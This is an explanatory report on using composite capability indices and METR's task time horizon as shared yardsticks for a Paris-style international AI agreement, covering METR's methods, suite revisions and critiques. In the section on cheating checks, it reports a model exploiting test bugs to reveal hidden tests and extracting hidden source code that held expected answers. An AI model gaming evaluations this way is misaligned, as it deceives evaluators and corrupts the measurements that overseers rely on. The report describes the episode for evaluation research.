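# Composite capability indices and task-horizon metrics as shared yardsticks for international AI pledges

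## What a shared number would do in a pledge-and-review agreement

In a pledge-and-review agreement, each state sets its own commitments and all the states periodically review them together. The method grew out of climate diplomacy, and its best-known example is the *Paris Agreement*, a December 2015 treaty under the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change. Several politicians and researchers now want a similar agreement for artificial intelligence.

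A joint review needs a common goal, preferably a numerical one, so that reviewers can tell whether a set of differing pledges is enough. Climate negotiators have a temperature goal, but AI has no equivalent. Two kinds of measure might serve. A composite capability index combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. A time horizon, which the evaluation organisation METR developed, is the length of task that a model has a stated chance (usually 50%) of completing. Task length is measured by the time a human expert needs.

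### How the Paris Agreement uses its temperature goal

The parties to the Paris Agreement aim to hold global warming "well below 2 °C" above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5 °C. Every five years, each party writes and submits its own plan, called a "nationally determined contribution", which must go further than the one before. The treaty does not assign any country a share of the overall goal. Each party must take domestic measures aimed at fulfilling its plan, but it has no legal duty to succeed.

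Review happens at two levels. Each country files an inventory of its greenhouse gas emissions, compiled by methods that the UN's climate science panel has accepted, and technical experts check the inventory and the country's progress on its own plan. The parties also hold a global stocktake to assess "collective progress" towards the long-term goals and inform the next round of plans. The first stocktake took place in 2023, and according to C2ES's *Paris Agreement Progress* (2025), the first full cycle of stocktake and new pledges ended in 2025. The treaty requires its compliance committee to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive".

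The country-level check could work without a shared number. If a government promised to close its coal plants by 2035, reviewers can check whether the plants have closed. The stocktake needs a shared number because it has to combine nearly two hundred plans into one answer.

Analysts can add up climate pledges because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally whichever country emits it, and conversion factors put other greenhouse gases into the same unit. They can then use a climate model to translate the total into degrees. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reproduces the UN Environment Programme's summary of such an exercise from October 2026. About two thirds of countries had submitted new plans, which would cut emissions by 11–15% between 2025 and 2035 if governments carried them out in full. A path that overshoots 1.5 °C as little as possible and returns to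 it by 2100 needs a cut of 45%.

The same UN report projects 2.6 °C of warming under the national plans, according to Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C*, and every further five years of emissions at the current level adds about 0.1 °C to the peak. At the 2025 rate of 58.4 billion tonnes a year, that is roughly 290 billion tonnes for a tenth of a degree. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) also projects 2.6 °C for the 2030 and 2035 targets, and 2.7 °C for the policies in force. The two projections are not fully independent, since both start from the same published pledges, but measuring the temperature itself requires no pledge data. NASA, the UK's Met Office and the EU's Copernicus service, among others, each keep their own temperature record, so a government that distrusts one can consult another.

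Even this yardstick needs conventions that the treaty leaves open, such as how many years to average over. *After Paris* (Perlo, 2025) reported in February 2025 that the previous twelve months had already exceeded 1.5 °C. Twenty months later the UN Environment Programme still called the breach "imminent", because it averages over decades. The programme also changed the path it uses to measure the shortfall in pledges. The gap in 2035 would have been 25 billion tonnes against the previous year's path, but is 16 billion against the new one. A careless reader could mistake the nine-billion-tonne difference for progress. The climate process is protected from that mistake because the instruments that measure temperature did not change.

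A good yardstick has not produced good results either. Climate Action Tracker's projected warming under current policies stayed at 2.6 °C from 2021 to 2024 and has since risen slightly. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* links this kind of failure to the pledges themselves, since states can promise too little or more than they can deliver, and few will criticise a neighbour when their own record is poor. On this precedent, a shared number for AI could at most make a shortfall visible and hard to dispute.

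### What the proposals for AI say about measurement

Most proposals for an "AI Paris Agreement" copy the pledges and reviews but leave out the goal. Ana Palacio, a former foreign minister of Spain, makes the fullest case in *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, published in Pearls and Irritations and first by Project Syndicate in 2026. Palacio wants voluntary commitments modeled on Paris, backed by the kind of testing and verification used in nuclear treaties. The agreement would include common definitions of frontier models (the most capable ones at a given date), thresholds for closer scrutiny, mandatory incident reports, shared evaluation standards, and independent testing. Palacio counts reliable measurement among the strengths of Paris, but none of these items would let reviewers at a stocktake judge whether the commitments together are enough.

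The Harvard International Review article proposes no measure either, and notes that most experts who compare the two fields prefer a scientific monitoring body to a treaty. Perlo considers Paris too weak a model and asks for binding agreements. Part of the argument is that climate negotiations began in the 1990s, before scientists had reached a strong consensus, so AI negotiators need not wait for one. The point is fair but limited, because scientists in 1995 could already measure temperature and were still debating the cause and future course of warming. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, at least asks what the limits are and how anyone would measure them, and expects any standard to need revision within a year or two.

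Proposals that do contain numbers mostly count computation. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed treaty proposals from 2023 onwards and found that most would regulate any model whose training exceeds a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary arithmetic steps of a computer. The suggested thresholds run from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Computation is a practical target for regulation because it depends on physical chips from a concentrated supply chain, but it is a proxy for capability and risk. More computation has tended to bring more capability, which can bring more risk, but better methods keep lowering the amount that a given capability requires. To account for this, one proposal has the parties meet every year to revise the threshold, and other researchers suggest revising it every couple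 of months. A threshold also only triggers scrutiny of single models, and does not describe a state of the world that the parties are jointly trying to reach or avoid.

The closest thing to a current proposal for a shared number concerns companies, not states. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Two months later, OpenAI's chief scientist recommended perplexity as a gauge for comparing developers in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity reflects how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training, and a lower score means better prediction. Developers would agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour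 had reached a concrete milestone.

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, soon objected that perplexity per token is not comparable between the two companies. Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word, which lowers the perplexity of each token and would make those models look closer to a limit than they are. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* but pointed out that pretraining loss, another expression of the same quantity, does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise solving problems and writing code.

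*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives Kaplan's figures. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal composite measure of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also fears that such a limit would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of unintended behaviour. The proposed remedy is to track several things at once, including the finished model's overall capability, which is what composite measures try to capture.

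### Two analogies with climate measurement

A 2023 proposal, modeled on the form of the temperature target, called on humanity to keep the growth of machine-learning training runs below 0.2 orders of magnitude a year until 2050. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the limit is equivalent to growth of 58% a year, or a doubling every 18 months. The proposal estimated that training runs were then growing by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, which would make them 100,000 times larger in ten years. Under the target, the same increase would take at least 25 years.

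The ceiling starts from 10^24 FLOP at the beginning of 2022, which gives for any year Y:

log10(largest permitted run) = 24 + 0.2 × (Y − 2022)

For 2026, the ceiling is about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a quarter of the estimated 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Under the ceiling, OpenAI would have had to wait until March 2029. The proposal deliberately set a fixed starting date in the past, because a ceiling that began on the day of agreement would reward anyone who delayed the talks. It also left out policies and reasons, in the hope that parties who disagreed about those could still accept the number.

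Raw computation has since become a poorer guide. A 2023 US executive order set its reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including ones that advanced the frontier, each took less than that to train, and often far less. The Chinese technology publication 机器之心 reported the disclosure in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

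The 2023 proposal includes a correction for this problem, the "effective training footprint". If a new method divides the computation needed to reach a particular test score by some factor, the footprint of every model that uses the method is multiplied by that factor. This is sensible, but finding the factor requires a reliable way to tell when two models are equally capable, so the computation target already depends on a measure of capability.

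Jacob Steinhardt, of the AI research organisation Transluce, drew the other analogy in 2026 and applied it directly to capability. Monitoring of temperature and atmospheric carbon dioxide, whose long rise is recorded in the Keeling curve, gave climate policy its foundation. Steinhardt wants measures that would do the same for AI and calls METR's time horizon a compelling example, arguing that an agent able to work unsupervised for a week poses different problems from one that manages a few minutes. Steinhardt concedes that choosing what to measure is harder for AI than it was for climate, where scientists understood the causal chain from emissions to warming.

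Steinhardt treats both the Keeling curve and the time horizon as measurements that orient strategy, and lists separately the instruments that make rules enforceable, such as the rollers regulators use to test a car's fuel consumption. Governments could use a Keeling curve for AI to see where the frontier stands, but not what any one of them had contributed. Carbon accounting never faced the difficulty of dividing a capability number among countries.

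Another difference is speed. Steinhardt says the time horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would grow nearly 400-fold in the five years between two Paris stocktakes, from a one-hour task to one that takes more than two months of full-time work.

### Some terms from the theory of testing

Both candidate measures start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules, used to compare models. A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes them. Suppose two models answer 97 and 98 out of 100 questions correctly. Chance alone moves scores in that range by a point or two, so the benchmark can't reliably distinguish the models, even if they differ greatly on harder tasks.

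Benchmark percentages are also a poor measure of improvement well before that point. Going from 50% to 60% need not represent the same improvement as going from 85% to 95%, where the remaining questions may be much harder. On an interval scale such as Celsius, a unit represents the same amount everywhere, so a one-degree rise is the same amount of warming at 5 °C as at 30 °C.

Item response theory, a family of statistical methods from educational testing, tackles both problems by estimating the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together, on one scale. In the simplest version the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between the two:

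chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. One more unit of ability raises the chance to 73%, a second to 88%, and a third to 95%. Because equal steps in ability produce smaller and smaller gains in the percentage, a benchmark score flattens near the top even though ability may still be rising steadily. The method can also link models that never took the same test, if enough other models took both. All this assumes that one underlying ability explains most of the results. If a model is very good at mathematics but very bad at planning, a single number doesn't show the difference, and the unit loses much of its meaning.

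Construct validity is the degree to which a number measures what people take it to measure. Scholefield and colleagues cite an example from the researcher Luca Righetti. A model that fails a biology test is probably not much use to someone who wants to build a biological weapon, but a model that passes can't necessarily help a novice build one, because answering questions is not the same as doing laboratory work. Righetti would prefer a test that would settle the matter, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts succeed with a model's help. Scholefield and colleagues add that just rewording prompts can shift benchmark results considerably, and that nobody yet knows how to make evaluations valid, reliable and comprehensive.

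### Six questions for any candidate measure

A measure of AI capability may be useful without fully meeting the high standard set by global temperature. Readers can use six questions to see where a proposed measure falls short.

1. Does it stay measurable as AI improves? A country that pledges in 2027 needs a reading in 2032 on the same scale. Thermometers do not run out of degrees, but a set of tasks runs out of hard tasks.
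2. Does it track the risk the pledge concerns? General ability can rise while a particular danger stays put, or the reverse.
3. Does a unit mean the same throughout? If it does not, a promise to gain no more than ten points a year is lax at one end of the scale and severe at the other.
4. Does it survive a change of tasks? Whoever maintains the measure will have to replace worn-out tasks. Statisticians speak of re-basing when such a change leaves old and new scores no longer directly comparable, and a stocktake that spans one cannot separate real movement from revision.
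5. Can anyone manipulate it? Developers normally want high scores, but under a limit they would want low ones. Kaplan warns, in the account by 凤凰网, that a company could change its training so that its loss looks worse while the model stays as strong, at almost no cost.
6. Can outsiders reproduce it? OpenAI and Anthropic each drew their loss curves from internal measurements. A government that distrusted a rival's figures would need access to the model, the scoring method and the tasks, and publishing the tasks lets developers train on them.

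## METR's time horizon: how it is computed and why it has been rebuilt

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California. It published its first time horizons in March 2025 and overhauled the underlying tasks in January and November 2026, because few tasks were left that the best models could fail. The calculation has changed less than the tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it, and METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes the organisation's practice up to May 2026.

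### Choosing the tasks

Every time horizon depends on a task suite, the set of tasks the models attempt. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks from three collections. Sixty-six are single decisions that take a software developer one to 30 seconds. Another 97, mostly from the HCAST collection, cover programming, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, and take from one minute to about 30 hours. The other seven come from RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning research problems that take an expert about eight hours each.

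One of the shortest tasks, picking out the shell script from four files, takes a person three seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine. One 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. One eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster by writing custom code for a graphics chip.

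A computer program marks every task. For tasks that produce a continuous score, METR sets a pass mark. Automatic marking makes the results easy to repeat, but it restricts the suite to tasks whose outcome a program can check.

METR also wants each task to be one coherent piece of work. It does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one in an hour. METR groups similar tasks, such as crosswords of different sizes, into families and weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

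### Timing people

METR measures how long a task takes by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt it. They have about five years of relevant experience on average and get broadly the same instructions and tools as the models. METR asks them to finish as fast as they can. Because they know nothing about the project beforehand, METR compares them to new hires or freelancers rather than to people who already know the code.

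METR calculates a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, leaving out failed ones. If one person finishes in two hours and another in eight, the task's length is the square root of 2 × 8, or four hours. An ordinary average would give five.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's public data on the 228 tasks in the second suite. About four people typically attempted each task. METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's value instead.

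Measured times and expert estimates are both rough. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. A task that an expert puts at four hours could therefore easily take one hour or 16. Averaging several attempts reduces the error, which is one reason to prefer measured times.

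### Running the models and looking for cheating

A language model only produces text, so METR connects it to a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and returns the results of its actions. METR first adjusts the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks, then gives the model six independent runs at every task in the main suite. Each run has a limit on time and on the amount of text, and is scored as a pass or a fail. The score does not reflect how long the model took, though models that succeed are typically several times faster than people.

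The thousand or so runs should take about a day. In practice, the infrastructure fails or a task needs fixing, and METR says the whole evaluation takes at least one to two weeks.

METR spends part of that time checking for cheating, by which it means exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff look for others by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the score.

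These decisions can largely determine the result. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same scaffold. In one task the model packaged exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The horizon depended heavily on whether METR counted such runs as failures or successes, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a guide to the measure, gives no robust figure for the model. Neither choice is clearly right, because counting a cheating run as a failure may understate the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success rewards the cheating.

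### From passes and failures to a time horizon

METR now has a length for every task and a success rate for every model on every task. For each model it fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The formula uses odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If t is the length of the task,

log-odds of success = a − b · log2(t)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The fit finds the values of a and b that best match the model's results. A higher a means a more able model. The slope, b, is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length raises log2(t) by one and so lowers the log-odds by b.

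METR's formula is close to the simplest one in item response theory, but METR bases each task's difficulty on how long the task takes humans instead of estimating it from the models' results. The time horizon is therefore measured in minutes and hours.

At a 50% chance of success the odds are one to one and the log-odds are zero, so the 50% horizon is the length at which a = b · log2(t). Suppose a model has a slope of 0.6 and a 50% horizon of four hours. With t in hours, log2(4) is 2, so a is 1.2. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, and the logarithm of 4 is 1.39. The 80% horizon is therefore the length at which

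1.39 = 1.2 − 0.6 · log2(t)

which gives log2(t) = −0.31 and t = 0.81 hours, or about 48 minutes. The same model has a 77% chance on a one-hour task, 35% on an eight-hour task and 23% on a 16-hour task.

The ratio between the two horizons depends only on the slope. At a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, which is roughly the ratio Kwa and colleagues found. At a slope of 1, the same model, with its 50% horizon of four hours, would have an 80% horizon of 92 minutes.

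A government worried about accidents might prefer a horizon at 99% reliability, which would be just over a minute for the model in the example. METR does not publish one because estimating it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

A model's chance of success can differ widely between tasks that are all about as long as its 50% horizon. METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at two hours and 17 minutes, and examined its results on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 passed about a third of them every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

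METR also publishes a 95% confidence interval with each value. To calculate it, METR randomly resamples task families, tasks and runs from its data many times and refits the curve to each sample. The interval mainly reflects uncertainty from which tasks happened to be in the suite.

### The seven-month doubling time and the first revision

Kwa and colleagues tested 13 models from 2019 to early 2025. The longest 50% horizon rose from about two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to around 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, doubling about every seven months. On a simple extrapolation, models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. They also noted that growth might have sped up in 2024.

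By December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon, at four hours and 49 minutes. The upper end of its interval was 21 hours because the suite contained only 14 tasks of eight hours or more.

METR responded in January 2026 with version 1.1. It changed 53 tasks, added 73 and removed 15, which brought the total to 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of those and used estimates for the rest. The upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its central value. METR also moved its evaluations from its own software to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute.

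METR then ran 14 of its 33 models again. The values below are 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% intervals for the newer suite.

| Model | Original suite | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
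| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

Both columns cover the same models. The older models' time horizons fell and the newer ones' rose, so the trend became steeper. The doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raised estimated annual growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. If governments had promised in 2025 to keep the doubling time above 150 days, they would have kept the promise under the original suite but broken it under version 1.1.

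METR attributes the changes mostly to the new tasks and to random variation, and thinks the added tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty. Changing the software mattered less overall, although it could shift individual models' horizons. On identical tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, and o3's fell from 94 to 78.

Index-makers would call this a re-basing, and METR handled it well by measuring old models on the new suite so that readers could compare. But this works only while the old models are available. Some were no longer publicly available, and the earliest would have needed substantial changes to the scaffold. To extend the trend back to 2019, METR had to combine old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new values for all later models. The doubling time over the whole period stayed at 196 days.

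### Running out of long tasks

Within weeks, the enlarged suite was almost too easy for new models. In February METR measured Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its 50% horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper limit is about 12 times the lower, which equals about two years of progress at a seven-month doubling time. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails, and few were left. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), for December to February, already describes the suite as "nearly saturated".

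Because there were so few failures to work from, small statistical choices began to affect the results. On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its fitting program, a penalty on steep slopes that had made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model passes almost all the short tasks, and a flatter curve through those successes falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the mistake had inflated the horizons of the best models. The correction lowered recent values by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less.

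In its March note, METR also tests other choices, mostly on Opus 4.6. In one test, it counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as passed. This could only improve the model's record, but the 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to nine. A few odd failures on easy tasks had been flattening the curve, and without them it fell more steeply and crossed 50% sooner. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. A measure that can fall when the model does better is awkward to write into a pledge, although METR found several alternative curves that are less sensitive to short tasks and that lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

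The note also compares public and private tasks. METR keeps about 85% of the suite private. On the private tasks alone, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 7 hours 11 minutes instead of 11 hours 59 minutes. The gap came almost entirely from high scores on a few RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the gap just reflects how much a handful of tasks can move the result.

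Errors in the human times probably also inflate the top values, because overestimated tasks are overrepresented among those that seem longest. METR's best guess is that removing these errors would cut the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out any figure from zero to 60%. Most of the alternatives still fall within the published intervals. METR thinks the largest uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks in the suite, which often changes the result by a factor of two in either direction.

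On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Metavert lists the model's horizon as at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and counts only five tasks of 16 hours or more among the suite's 228 tasks. Nguyen and Fithian note that the published series for this suite stopped with that model. When METR (2026) examined Claude Opus 5.5 in September, before its release, the capability testing used only five tasks over ten business days.

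### The November 2026 suite

METR published its next suite, TH2, on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the suite together with a model called MCI, whose method has its own appendix.

TH2 contains tasks that experts think would take people far longer than those in the original suite. METR also added some open-ended tasks that call for judgment and that people have to mark. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the results, partly from reporting by The Information. According to this summary, recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that frontier models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

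A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth in a year, compared with a little over threefold at a doubling time of seven months. Much of the difference comes from the period over which the trend is drawn, so the new figure does not show that progress suddenly doubled in speed. In January, METR's version 1.1 had already given doubling times of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024, and the new figure of about 110 days falls between them.

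If a week means 40 hours and the new rate continues, frontier models would reach a horizon of 167 hours, or one working month, around the middle of 2027. That is more than a year before the earliest date in the 2025 extrapolation. Individual forecasts have been both too high and too low. In January 2026 Cotra, who has since joined METR, expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year and thought 40 hours was near the upper end of what was likely. After Opus 4.6, Cotra raised that guess to more than 100 hours.

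The top values now depend heavily on expert opinion. Faisal reports that most of the human times in TH2 are estimates. If the experts were all wrong by the same factor, every horizon would be wrong by that factor too, but the doubling time would still be correct. The doubling time would be wrong if the error grew with the length of the task. Suppose experts judge one-hour tasks correctly but estimate 40 hours for tasks that take 20. A model that progressed from the one-hour tasks to the 20-hour tasks would appear to have gained one doubling more than it had, which is 3.6 months of progress at the current rate. Only timing people on the long tasks could reveal such an error.

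### What longer tasks cost

Even for the first suite, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts to time the tasks. These attempts took 2,529 hours in total, or about three hours each. Only around half of the attempts on the longer tasks succeeded (286 of 558), and the average completion time excludes the failed ones.

The labour required grows in proportion to the horizon. Thirty tasks of 40 hours, with four attempts at each, would take 4,800 hours of skilled work, almost twice the total for the whole 2025 suite. If half the attempts succeeded, each usable time would take two full weeks of someone's labour. METR would also have to design the tasks, write the scoring programs and check both for loopholes. If the frontier horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a suite whose longest tasks are ten times the current horizon would last about a year before the leading models' horizon reached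 the length of those tasks.

Over the five years between two Paris stocktakes, that rate would multiply the horizon about 100,000-fold, compared with nearly 400-fold at the seven-month rate. The trend may well slow before then, but a five-year pledge in this unit would require tasks longer than any that people could be tested on.

Very long tasks are also hard to find. Cotra notes that a typical one-hour task, such as debugging a failing test, is nearly impossible to split between several people, whereas a month-long software project usually divides into parts that a team can work on at once. Longer projects therefore have a harder time meeting METR's condition that a task be one coherent piece of work. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. That would change the unit again, and timing whole teams would cost even more.

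### Which models METR leaves out

METR says its results are not a complete record of the most capable models. It has limited capacity, prioritizes evaluations that help assess the risks from autonomous AI, and sometimes tests a model out of curiosity. In May 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon. Its policy is to publish a time horizon once the model is public and METR is confident in the estimate, so models used only inside a company do not appear.

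To test an open model, METR must also find a hosting company that runs it reliably and, because most of the tasks are secret, keeps no record of inputs or outputs. During 2025 METR added several Chinese models to its results, from DeepSeek-R1 in March to Kimi K2 Thinking in November. Every model it added from then until the notice of May 2026 came from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. A stocktake held that month would have had no recent result for any Chinese developer.

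## Whether the time horizon measures what it seems to measure

Even if the series of time horizons were complete and up to date, people could still disagree about what the hours mean. According to *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer on Substack, a policymaker with time for only one indicator should arguably follow the time horizon. Witkin concludes in *Against the METR graph*, an essay in the AI publication Transformer, that the graph "cannot be saved".

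The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Critics may doubt the level (how long a given model's horizon is), the trend (how fast horizons grow), or the meaning (what a model with that horizon can do outside the test). METR defends the trend much more firmly than the level. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) wrote that it had "no idea" whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, but it stood by a long-run doubling time of six to seven months.

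### Equal multiples, unequal gains

METR draws its graph so that every doubling of the horizon takes up the same height, which invites readers to treat each doubling as an equal step. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this in October 2026 on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption:

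log-odds of success = ability − b · f(log2(t))

As before, t is the length of the task. The curve f converts human time into difficulty for a model, and it can bend but can't slope downwards. Both f and b are the same for every model. In a fuller version, each task also has its own difficulty, scattered around the curve, because one one-hour task can be much harder than another. If METR's assumption were right, f would be a straight line.

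Longer tasks are more difficult for the models over most of the range, but between two and 30 minutes difficulty hardly rises with length. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves on tasks left out of the fitting, and on average the curves predicted success better than a straight line on all 12 scores they used.

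The way METR timed people may explain part of the flat region. METR watched recordings of 50 human attempts, and Witkin quotes its finding that on tasks of five to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A ten-minute task could therefore involve as little as two and a half minutes of actual work.

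The new method changes the estimates most for models of the GPT-4 era, with horizons between two and 15 minutes. For the strongest current models, it nearly agrees with the old one. Nguyen and Fithian also don't dispute the exponential growth. When they rescaled their ability estimates to fit METR's graph, the two series were almost identical. METR's graph therefore tracks ability well, even where the minutes on its axis are wrong.

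Longer tasks could bring the problem back. The tasks in this dataset stop at about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason for difficulty to keep rising in a straight line beyond that. If difficulty were flat between a working week of 40 hours and a working month of 167, a small improvement would quadruple the horizon and put a country that had promised to limit the doubling time in breach. A steep stretch would hide real progress. Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading horizons together with the conversion curve, and a review body could require METR to publish both. Other measures have a similar problem. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units.

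### Errors in the human times

Witkin's main complaint is about the people METR timed on the tasks. For HCAST, the largest of the original task collections, METR recruited 140 engineers, mostly through its employees' professional networks. It paid them $50–100 an hour, plus bonuses for succeeding and for being fastest. Since only one person per task could win the speed bonus, Witkin thinks most of them would have earned more by working slowly. On problems in METR's own code, METR found that its engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than outsiders like these.

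METR agrees that more skilled or better-informed people would be faster. In its January note, METR describes several of these choices as judgment calls and says that making them consistently mattered most. Using ordinary averages instead of geometric means, for example, would raise average times by about 25%. METR left out failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length.

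METR treats each human time as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in those times through to the horizons and doubling times. Ordinary uncertainty widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%. But if all the human times were off in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, horizons would move by a factor of 2.3. A four-hour horizon could then really be one hour and 44 minutes, or more than nine hours. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation.

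ErnestScribbler also found that accounting for failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28–47%. METR's March note on modelling found a correction that would lower them. METR added extra random error to the task lengths, measured how far the horizons rose, and extrapolated backwards to estimate the horizons without any error. This cut the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to seven hours and 38 minutes, or to five hours and 20 minutes on METR's private tasks alone. ErnestScribbler's correction and METR's overall guess of a 30% cut would, by coincidence, roughly cancel, but a review body that adopted only one of them would get a quite different horizon.

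The doubling time is less sensitive to errors in estimated task length because METR's tasks cover such a wide range. The longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest, a span of roughly 13 doublings. If METR had overestimated the length of only the longest tasks by a factor of two, one of those doublings would be false, an error of about 8%.

The same mistake matters much more over a short period, such as the one a stocktake would look at. A rise from one hour to 12 is only 3.6 doublings, so if one of them were false, more than a quarter of the measured progress would disappear. METR's January note credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with warning that most of the longer tasks lack measured human times, so METR could be misjudging the acceleration in 2025.

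Estimated human times have already changed a trend that METR measured. Its original study also applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of real programming tasks whose human times were estimates. The doubling time on those tasks was under three months, and METR attributed the difference from its main result to the estimates. Most of the human times in its November 2026 suite are also estimates.

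It is unclear whether the remaining errors make METR's estimate of growth too high or too low. Witkin suspects that specialists would reduce the time for long tasks more than for short ones, which would mean that true growth is slower than METR's figure. ErnestScribbler worries that METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, whose speed would make those tasks look too short. True growth would then be faster than METR's figure. METR has data that could test ErnestScribbler's explanation, and ErnestScribbler has asked for it.

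### Too few tasks, on familiar subjects

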